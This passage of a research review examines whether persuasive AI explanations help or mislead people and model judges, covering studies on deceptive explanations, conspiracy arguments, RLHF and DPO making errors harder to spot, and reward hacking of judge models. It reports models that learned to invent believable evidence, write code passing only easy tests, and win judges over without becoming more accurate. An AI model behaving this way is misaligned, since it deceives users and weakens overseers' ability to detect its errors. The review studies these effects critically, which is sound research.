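Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Ratings of headlines moved by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. But people who already doubt a false headline have little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms their doubts, while a deceptive explanation contradicts those doubts. The difference may therefore come from people's prior beliefs and not from the quality of the explanations.

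The researchers sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were true. For a false headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change, a valid explanation would be "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than all other sources combined", because it would prove the headline if it were true. "Vaccine factories use electricity" is true but invalid, because the headline doesn't follow from it.

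Invalid deceptive reasons were less effective than valid ones for false headlines. In the study's regression, average belief in these headlines was 2.35 with an invalid reason and 2.58 with a valid one. Readers seem to have noticed some gaps in the logic, which suggests that persuasiveness depends at least somewhat on the quality of the reasoning. For true headlines, though, invalid reasons lowered belief as much as valid ones. The size of the difference for false headlines is also uncertain, because the regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, but the text describes an analysis of only those with explanations.

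People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more influenced by deceptive reasons for believing the headline.

### Misleading with true facts

Requiring accuracy would solve the problem if false statements were its main cause. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using conversations instead of single explanations. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

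The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its pro-conspiracy conversations fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory despite the instruction to support it. Belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under this instruction, so the remaining false claims don't fully explain the remaining rise. A model can select true facts that point to a false conclusion, as in the example about government.

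In the first two experiments, participants also rated the pro-conspiracy arguments as stronger than the arguments against. In the first, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the averages were 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5. Someone ranking the conversations by rated argument strength would have put the misleading ones first. However, a broader rating of the models, pooled over all four experiments, was higher when they argued against the theories.

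### How much persuasion reveals about truth

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered science, logic and probability questions with known answers, then discussed some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the model argued against correct answers that participants had given with an average confidence of 95 per cent. After a conversation, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent after a one-line message that stated the wrong answer without reasons. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation rather than from knowing what the AI recommended.

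When people were initially unsure, the model was no more successful with true answers than with false ones (76 per cent for true answers and 82 per cent for false ones in the first experiment). When people were confident, the model seemed to do better with true answers. In the fourth experiment, which used mostly confident answers and assigned true and false positions at random, GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time with true answers and 63 per cent with false ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones.

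These rates show how much a reader could learn from having been persuaded. If half of the recommended answers are true, the share of successful recommendations that are true is

$$\frac{0.78}{0.78 + 0.63} = 0.55$$

for GPT-5 and 0.66 for the human advisers. Being persuaded by GPT-5 would therefore raise the probability that its answer was right only from 50 to 55 per cent. The model was more persuasive than the humans overall, but its success was weaker evidence of truth.

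### Explanations written to order

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which answer the model had to defend. They also tended to make choices that favored a strong effect. Ajwani and colleagues skipped questions on which the wrong answer would contradict the given facts, Palta and colleagues chose GPT-4o because people found its arguments the most believable, and Danry and colleagues selected the explanations that best matched each headline. The results show that a model can make wrong answers more convincing, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the answer is correct. The experiments didn't measure how often this happens when a model explains its own mistakes.

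Errors could be easier to detect in explanations of honest mistakes. If a model gets a sum wrong, for instance, the error may be visible in its working. But errors could also be harder to detect if the reader shares the misunderstanding behind the mistake. Telling a model to persuade may not matter much, since Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications misled model judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones.

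The evidence from decision tasks with people is mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people answering questions from a law school admission test recovered from an AI's wrong predictions 47.5 per cent of the time with a language model's explanations and 27.5 per cent without them. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate.

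## Effects of explanations on people's decisions

A persuasive explanation could help people decide correctly if it persuaded them mainly when the AI was right. To test this, researchers need a task with known answers and a record of how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. In a choice between two options, those rates determine people's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,F_{\text{right}} + (1-p)(1-F_{\text{wrong}})$$

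Here $p$ is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, $F_{\text{right}}$ is how often people follow a right prediction, and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often they follow a wrong one.

Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and people follow 80 per cent of its right predictions and 65 per cent of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 66.5 per cent. If an explanation raises both rates by 5 points, accuracy rises to 68.5 per cent, although people are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If it raises the rate for right predictions by 5 points and the rate for wrong ones by 12, the gain disappears.

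Lukassen and colleagues used only language models as judges. They suspect that fluent text sways people even more easily than it sways models, so good explanations would help people less than their quality suggests. Experiments with people partly support this, but the results are less clear than the researchers' summaries of them.

### Three styles of explanation for the same prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly. They recruited 320 people online and showed them short tables of facts about individuals. Half predicted whether a school student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Participants also saw a prediction by GPT-4o next to the facts, which was right about two-thirds of the time for students and three-quarters of the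 time for incomes.

For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and three other groups also saw an explanation the model had written. The researchers had asked the model simply to explain its prediction for the first of these three groups, to use "a persuasive style" for the second, and to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third. They used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, and the explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

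One case was a 28-year-old executive with large investment gains who worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. It wrote in its neutral explanation that her hours were less than full-time, but that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. In the propaganda version, it called her "a beacon of success and prosperity" and her short hours "a strategic choice". Both texts explained away the main evidence against the prediction, so the neutral one was one-sided despite its tone.

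Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each one, and then learned whether they had been right. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, and chance alone produces values of about 1. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

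Reliance, the share of decisions in which people followed the AI, differed across conditions (F = 3.15, p = 0.03), but not in the order the researchers expected. It was significantly higher with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive explanation was not quite significant (p < 0.09), and reliance seemed to drop back with the propaganda version.

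The experiment could easily have missed a small change in accuracy, such as the 2-point gain in the example above. With 80 people in each condition and 20 decisions per person, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

Marusich and colleagues also ran unplanned analyses. In every condition, people followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones. This gap seemed smaller when people saw explanations, because they followed wrong predictions more often. About 30 per cent of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23 per cent when they saw either of the more persuasive explanations. This difference was not statistically significant.

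People also took longer to decide when they saw the propaganda version. The researchers displayed the explanations word by word and started timing when the last word appeared. But the words appeared at roughly 16 a second, far faster than most people read, so participants could have spent the extra time reading, weighing the argument or working out what to make of the tone.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the propaganda version may not have been more persuasive. Software that detects persuasive language confirmed that the three kinds of text differed, but the researchers acknowledge that the more persuasive style also brought exaggerated and manipulative language. A reader who laughs at "a beacon of success" is probably not persuaded by it. If persuasion means getting people to follow the prediction, the neutral explanation was at least as persuasive as the other two. So the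 study shows that a more persuasive style need not persuade people more, but it can't show what happens to accuracy as explanations get better at making people follow the prediction.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the three styles differed in broadly the same way, but did not test those texts on people. Their result agrees with older research on explanations that list the factors behind a prediction. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people given such explanations often make no better decisions than people given only the prediction. One exception is an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, in which explanations helped people decide which mushrooms to pick.

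### Exam questions that most people could not solve

When an AI is usually right, people can improve their accuracy just by trusting it more. A test in which half of its answers are wrong removes that advantage. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used such a test, with mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

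Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Two others also saw either R1's reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering) or a summary of that trace. The last two saw the answers along with text by another model, DeepSeek V3, which argued either that each answer was correct or both for and against it.

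| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

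The paper's figures are not entirely consistent, but the differences are small. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy should be the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This gives

$$W = C + 100 - 2A$$

where $W$ is the percentage of wrong answers accepted, $C$ the percentage of correct answers accepted and $A$ the accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different values of $C$. With those values, people accepted about 53 per cent of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 58 per cent with a one-sided argument, 55 per cent with a reasoning trace and 47 per cent with arguments on both sides.

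The last column of the table uses the researchers' main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, the answer alone did worst, even though people who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers. The two measures have different denominators. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, false trust is

$$\frac{W}{W + C}$$

When people saw the answer alone, wrong answers made up 47.3 per cent of the answers they accepted (54.2/(54.2 + 60.4)). The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of correct answers by nearly 14, so this share fell.

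Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their own ratio for false trust was highest for the answer alone. They suggest that people who knew little about the subject could not judge an answer at all without an explanation.

The researchers also conclude that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but people who saw a reasoning trace were just as accurate. The signal detection measures that Cai and colleagues used for model judges help to separate this ability from a general readiness to accept answers. Discriminability ($d'$) was 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.44 for the one-sided argument, 0.54 for the two-sided text and 0.57 for the trace. The criterion for accepting an answer was nearly the same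 for the answer alone (−0.18) and the two-sided text (−0.19), but lower for the trace (−0.39) and the one-sided argument (−0.42). Taken at face value, these figures mean that every kind of explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and that the trace and the one-sided argument also made them readier to accept any answer.

These differences may be mostly noise. The paper uses the word "significantly" but reports no significance tests for them. Each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two acceptance rates has a standard error of about 7 points. By this rough calculation, neither the two-sided text's 7-point advantage over the answer alone nor its 11-point advantage over the one-sided argument is significant.

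The strongest evidence of a benefit is for one-sided arguments and traces. With either one, people accepted correct answers 14 to 15 percentage points more often than with the answer alone. The difference is about twice the standard error, but the evidence is still weak because there were several comparisons and each person made several judgments.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model wrote afterwards, and for only 56.5 per cent of the traces, which R1 produced while reaching its answer.

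When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it accurately 56 per cent of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time and judged it accurately 67 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that finding a trace helpful made people less accurate, because someone who has already decided that an answer is wrong may be reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful. But a favourable rating was a good sign that the reader had accepted the answer, not that the answer was correct.

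### Screening proposals without a right answer

In many decisions, the AI's advice concerns a matter of opinion. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with social aims. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for a health equity challenge. Of the evaluators, 72 were experts, here meaning MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were volunteers from its wider community.

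The evaluators used a list of objective and subjective criteria to decide whether each proposal should pass to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers describe these rationales as plausible narratives rather than accounts of the model's internal workings.

Evaluators who received either kind of AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The rationale made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. Evaluators followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 points more often if they came with a rationale. So rationales had the most influence where evaluators had no fact to check them against. The rationales that Elaraby and colleagues ranked also concerned matters of judgment.

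*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 screening decisions. Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. They complied more when rationales were included, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. The analysis linked this compliance to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the criteria. There were also signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

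A newer version of the research is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without rationales improved the quality of decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they wrongly rejected substantially more proposals.

"Wrongly" here means against the judgment of an independent expert panel. The panel is a useful standard, but experts can misjudge which early ideas will succeed, especially unconventional ones.

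The researchers say that rationales replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text, but their data on mouse clicks complicate this explanation. In the earlier analysis, evaluators who clicked more on advice to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. The rationale may have given evaluators who looked closely claims to dispute. Alternatively, evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to look for grounds to overrule it.

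Expertise made no detectable difference to these effects, in contrast to a medical study covered by DHInsights, in which people judged skin conditions with AI help. The model's explanations often relied on unclear visual features but convinced people without medical training. Clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. The tasks may account for the difference, because a dermatologist can check whether a feature is visible in a photograph, while a connection with a funding programme doesn't provide a similar way to check whether an idea is promising.

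### Arguments on both sides

All of the explanations so far, apart from the two-sided ones in the exam study, support the AI's answer. Si and colleagues had already tried a two-sided approach in 2023, when they tested language models as a fact-checking aid and gave people evidence both for and against a claim. In its review of earlier work, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) credits this approach with reducing overreliance, which is following an AI when it is wrong. It also notes that measures against overreliance often take more time or leave people less satisfied than a recommendation with an ordinary explanation. If raters prefer explanations that are quick and pleasant to read, they could give lower ratings to ones that prevent mistakes.

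A related idea is "evaluative AI", in which a system sets out the evidence for and against the options and leaves people to weigh it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this design with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people lost less accuracy with evaluative AI, and the benefit was greatest when the error was a near miss. However, the reasons they wrote for their decisions in these cases were not reliably better.

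Two-sided text can also raise doubts about correct answers, as it did in Palta and colleagues' experiment, and the objections don't have to be good ones to do so. In one example from the exam study, R1 had correctly worked out an integral as π²/4 − 2. DeepSeek V3 had been told to give reasons why the answer might be incorrect, so it listed errors that a person could make on any problem of this type: misapplying the symmetry rule, forgetting a factor of one half, or getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step, which would turn the result into π²/4 + 2. R1 had made none of these mistakes.

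Such objections may be particularly unhelpful to people who can solve the problem themselves. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw the two-sided text judged the AI's answer accurately 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those who saw the answer alone. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was 64 per cent with the two-sided text and 47 per cent with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since people who already know the answer have little to gain from a list of possible errors.

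Contrast, which Elaraby and colleagues linked to persuasiveness, means criticising the rejected option. It is easy to confuse with two-sided text, which also includes points against the recommendation. Suppose an AI recommends supplier A over supplier B. An explanation with contrast might be that A delivers faster and B had to recall a product last year. A two-sided explanation would add that A costs 20 per cent more and that B has since fixed the fault. The first explanation gives readers more reasons to agree but leaves out the points against A that would help them discover a mistaken recommendation. Contrast can still be informative, because readers can check whether B really had a recall.

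A persuasiveness ranking would therefore tend to reward contrast and penalise two-sided text. In the exam study, people accepted 66 per cent of all answers when shown a one-sided argument and 57 per cent when shown arguments on both sides. A ranking by acceptance rate would put the one-sided argument first, although the people who read it were slightly less accurate.

Whether the one-sided argument or the two-sided text leads to better decisions depends on how often the AI is right. The figures below come from applying the formula at the start of this section to the acceptance rates in the exam study, assuming those rates would stay the same with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, people would judge 71 per cent of its answers correctly with the one-sided argument and 66 per cent with the two-sided text. The two-sided text is better only when the AI is right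 less than about 64 per cent of the time.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the two-sided text remains the better choice until the AI's accuracy reaches about 90 per cent.

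## Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Explanations that make readers accept right and wrong answers alike rank high on persuasiveness. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score that gives no credit for this. The score measures error verifiability, or how well a justification lets readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The balanced score

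A rater judges whether a model's answers are correct in two settings. In the answer-only setting, the rater sees the question and the answer. In the other, the rater also reads the justification.

The verdict without the justification and the true status of the answer together put each answer into one of four cells:

- false positive: the answer is wrong, but the rater accepted it;
- true negative: the answer is wrong, and the rater rejected it;
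- false negative: the answer is correct, but the rater rejected it;
- true positive: the answer is correct, and the rater accepted it.

For each cell, Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of answers that the rater judges correctly after reading the justification. The balanced score is the average of the four shares:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

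For example, $v_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of previously missed errors that the rater catches with the justification. Each cell has the same weight, however many answers it contains.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and two raters start with the same verdicts, both missing ten of the 20 errors. After reading the model's justifications, rater A accepts every answer. Rater B uses the justifications to catch six of the ten missed errors and changes no other verdicts.

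| Cell | Answers | Rater A judges correctly | Rater B judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 10 | 0 (0.0) | 6 (0.6) |
| True negative | 10 | 0 (0.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| False negative | 10 | 10 (1.0) | 0 (0.0) |
| True positive | 70 | 70 (1.0) | 70 (1.0) |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Rater A judges 80 of the 100 answers correctly but scores only 0.5, and would still score 0.5 if the model were right 99 per cent of the time. Rater B judges 86 correctly and scores 0.65, but would also have scored 0.5 if the justifications hadn't changed any of B's verdicts.

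A score can exceed 0.5 even if the justifications did not help. A rater who ignored them and judged every answer again, with an 85 per cent chance of being right each time, would score about 0.85. To separate the effect of the justifications from the effect of judging again, a study would need raters who judge the same answers twice without justifications.

### Students and model raters

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They used language models' verdicts to choose ten answers for each of four groups, so half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them, and had about three minutes for each answer.

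The students' accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them, or about 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152. A difference of four judgments could easily be chance. The students had also passed a test that involved finding errors in model-written solutions, so they may have had less to gain from justifications than ordinary readers.

The main experiments use three language models as raters: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers decided how much reasoning to allow the raters by comparing them with the students.

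| What the model raters did | Accuracy | Agreement with students (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer alone, without reasoning | 0.550 | 0.065 |
| Judged the answer alone, after reasoning | 0.850 | 0.481 |
| Judged the answer and justification, without reasoning | 0.848 | 0.501 |
| Judged the answer and justification, after reasoning | 0.908 | 0.488 |

The researchers chose the second and third rows for their other experiments because these were closest to the students. As a result, the two settings differ in both reasoning and justification. If a rater rejects a bare answer and then accepts it with a justification, the justification may have misled the rater, or the rater may have missed the error because they had too little time to think.

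A kappa of about 0.5 is usually called moderate, though Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as high. With half of the answers wrong, the accuracies in the table would give a kappa of about 0.47 for bare answers and 0.43 for answers with justifications even if the students and the model raters made their mistakes independently. So although the model raters were about as accurate as the students, there is little evidence that the same justifications misled both.

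### What training changes

Developers usually train a base model further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to write more like the preferred one. Zhu and colleagues used four sets of questions to follow two small models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from the base model to the final release.

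They conclude that this training greatly improved accuracy but left verifiability flat or worse. Accuracy did rise, by as much as 56 percentage points, but so did the balanced score, which was 0.05 to 0.13 higher for the final model than for the base model in all eight combinations of model and question set. Training helped raters recognise correct answers but did not help them catch errors. Averaged over the eight combinations, the two cells for correct answers rose from 0.55 to 0.76, while the two for wrong answers went from 0.72 to 0.71.

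The researchers' main evidence of harm is the change between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows this change for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 0.659 | 0.822 |
| False-positive cell | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| True-negative cell | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| False-negative cell | 0.872 | 0.889 |
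| True-positive cell | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced score | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Raters caught fewer errors after DPO, especially errors they had missed without a justification. The balanced score also fell for OLMo on GSM8K, but it rose for both models on the other three question sets. In all eight combinations of model and question set, raters with justifications became more likely to accept answers they had rejected alone, whether those answers were correct or wrong. Cai and colleagues found a similar general shift towards acceptance when they gave explanations to model judges.

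The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 may also be noise. Each set had 200 questions, so after DPO there were only about 36 wrong answers to divide between two cells. The paper includes three sets of results for the final Tulu model on GSM8K, and the score for the false-positive cell is 0.656 in one, 0.506 in another and 0.424 in the third. The first score differs from each of the other two by more than the supposed effect of DPO.

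Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Grok-4 answered 72 per cent of questions correctly and scored 0.539, while OLMo 2 answered 56 per cent correctly and scored 0.654. When raters saw Grok-4's justifications, they accepted about 80 per cent of the wrong answers they had rejected without them. Grok-4 gave over 50 wrong answers on this test, so that result does not depend on just a few cases.

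The evidence from the mathematics tests is weaker. On MATH500, the set of competition problems, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 were right at least 98 per cent of the time, so three or four wrong answers determined half of each model's score. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest balanced score on that test (0.833) even though it was right 90 per cent of the time, far more often than any of the three small models.

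### Are the wrong answers more convincing?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes all of a model's responses more fluent, so justifications of wrong answers look more convincing and lose the signs that would have revealed the error. This is plausible, but they did not measure how fluent or convincing the justifications were.

Alternatively, the errors themselves may have changed. As a model improves, it stops making easy mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice however it describes them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model checkers flagged 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions in reasoning but only 30 to 68 per cent of missing premises, which were also the hardest errors for people to spot. If DPO removed contradictions and left the missing premises, raters would catch fewer errors even if the writing were no more fluent.

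A direct test would hold the answers fixed, as Cai and colleagues did. The models would justify the same right and wrong answers before and after DPO. One group of readers would judge whether the answers were correct, and another would rate how convincing the justifications were. If the researchers' explanation is right, DPO would raise the ratings for wrong answers, and readers would accept more wrong answers where the ratings rose most. The two groups would have to be similar, because readers may find different things convincing. Cai and colleagues' judges agreed poorly on which of 41 persuasive techniques worked best (an intraclass correlation of about 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

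DPO could also affect how readily a model expresses doubt. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8 per cent of its own errors before DPO and about 45 per cent afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO made a small model's confidence a worse predictor of its accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence. This second DPO result may not apply to training on ordinary preferences, because the rejected response in the paper's arithmetic training pairs was always blank. A model trained to prefer any answer to a blank one might well become overconfident.

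### Training on people's approval

Researchers had raised the same concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an earlier form of preference training. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses people will approve of, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training made errors harder for people to find.

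The researchers trained now-obsolete models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one reward model on judgments of such arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

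Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The outputs were barely more accurate after RLHF, but people approved of them more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Training | Mistaken judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
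|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This removes much of the difference in difficulty that could explain Zhu and colleagues' result. The researchers also read the outputs and found that the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model made up. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read than before training.

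*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each in training. In about 87 per cent of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good, not on whether it was true.

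Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors were harder to spot. The original researchers replied that they had left out information deliberately, because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

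The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but they are poor evidence about well-run RLHF. They may be better evidence about persuasiveness. A reward model that scores an argument without seeing the passage is much like a judge who ranks rationales without checking the facts, and training against it made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers without making the model more accurate.

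Later experiments with model judges support this explanation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used DPO to train a model on its own verdicts about its arithmetic answers. The judge's approval rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Approval was not inflated when Zhou used the same method but rewarded correct answers, which suggests that the reward caused the inflation, not DPO itself. Accuracy was low because the models had little room to reason before answering. The gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller when they could reason at length.

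Zhou also found that a judge accepted 1 per cent of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, and 72 per cent when it was told to recompute the answer but did not have to commit to one. Zhu and colleagues' raters gave a verdict as soon as they saw a justification, so they might have been able to find some of the errors they missed.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the content of responses. RLHF raised the share of responses rated perfect to over 80 per cent, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and the misleading use of true statements.

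Criticism during training can help a judge keep detecting errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker judge model's verdicts about its mathematics solutions. The judge gradually lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge kept this ability for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it had learned to win by writing at length.

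### Adding information from outside the justification

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of rewriting a justification to make errors easier to find without changing the answer. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language all lowered the balanced score on GSM8K, by up to 0.08, and had mixed effects elsewhere. They also rewrote each model's least confident justifications to sound uncertain. This helped little, and hedging every justification usually worked at least as well, because the models' confidence often did not indicate when they were wrong.

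Two methods helped, and both use information that the original justification lacks. Reflect-and-rephrase uses the model's other attempts at the same question. A rewriting model mentions disagreements between these attempts as possible errors. Its instructions are that the result "should NOT be a persuasive proof".

Suppose a shop takes 20 per cent off a £100 coat and then another £10. A model answers £72 because it subtracted the £10 first, but most of its other attempts give £70. The rewritten justification would keep the answer of £72 and include a warning that the discounts may be in the wrong order.

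This method raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models tested on both sets of mathematics problems. It did not work reliably on factual questions. On TruthfulQA, which is about popular misconceptions, it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069. A likely reason is that several attempts can repeat the same misconception, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

Oracle-rephrase is for factual questions and uses a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) as a fact-checker. The rewriting model lists the claims in a justification, the fact-checker checks each one, and the rewriting model adds a visible note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify. This raised scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA by 0.026 to 0.086. But the gain does not show that the model's own reasons have become more informative, because the reader is partly relying on the fact-checker, which can also be wrong.

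Researchers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check, though this can make the models less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, compared two ways to do this on arithmetic problems. A model trained with an earlier method answered 22.3 per cent correctly, compared with 57.0 per cent for one trained only to solve the problems. When a separate model translated the solver's work into a more checkable form, accuracy was 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

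### What the score requires

The balanced score needs enough wrong answers to fill two of its cells. For a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 5,000 questions to collect 100 errors. Because of its equal weights, the score also does not predict how often a user of such a model will judge correctly in practice, since most of the answers they see are correct. Reporting the four cells separately avoids some of this difficulty and shows whether a gain came from catching errors or from confirming correct answers.

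The score also depends on knowing which answers are correct. Zhu and colleagues had answer keys for arithmetic and academic knowledge, but there is no answer key for whether bodily autonomy is a better argument against compulsory vaccination than loss of trust in medicine. Someone could use the annotators' majority choice as the key, as Elaraby and colleagues did to measure how well models chose. The score would then measure whether a rationale helped readers agree with the majority, so a rationale that gave them a good reason to disagree would score badly.

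## Persuasiveness and faithfulness

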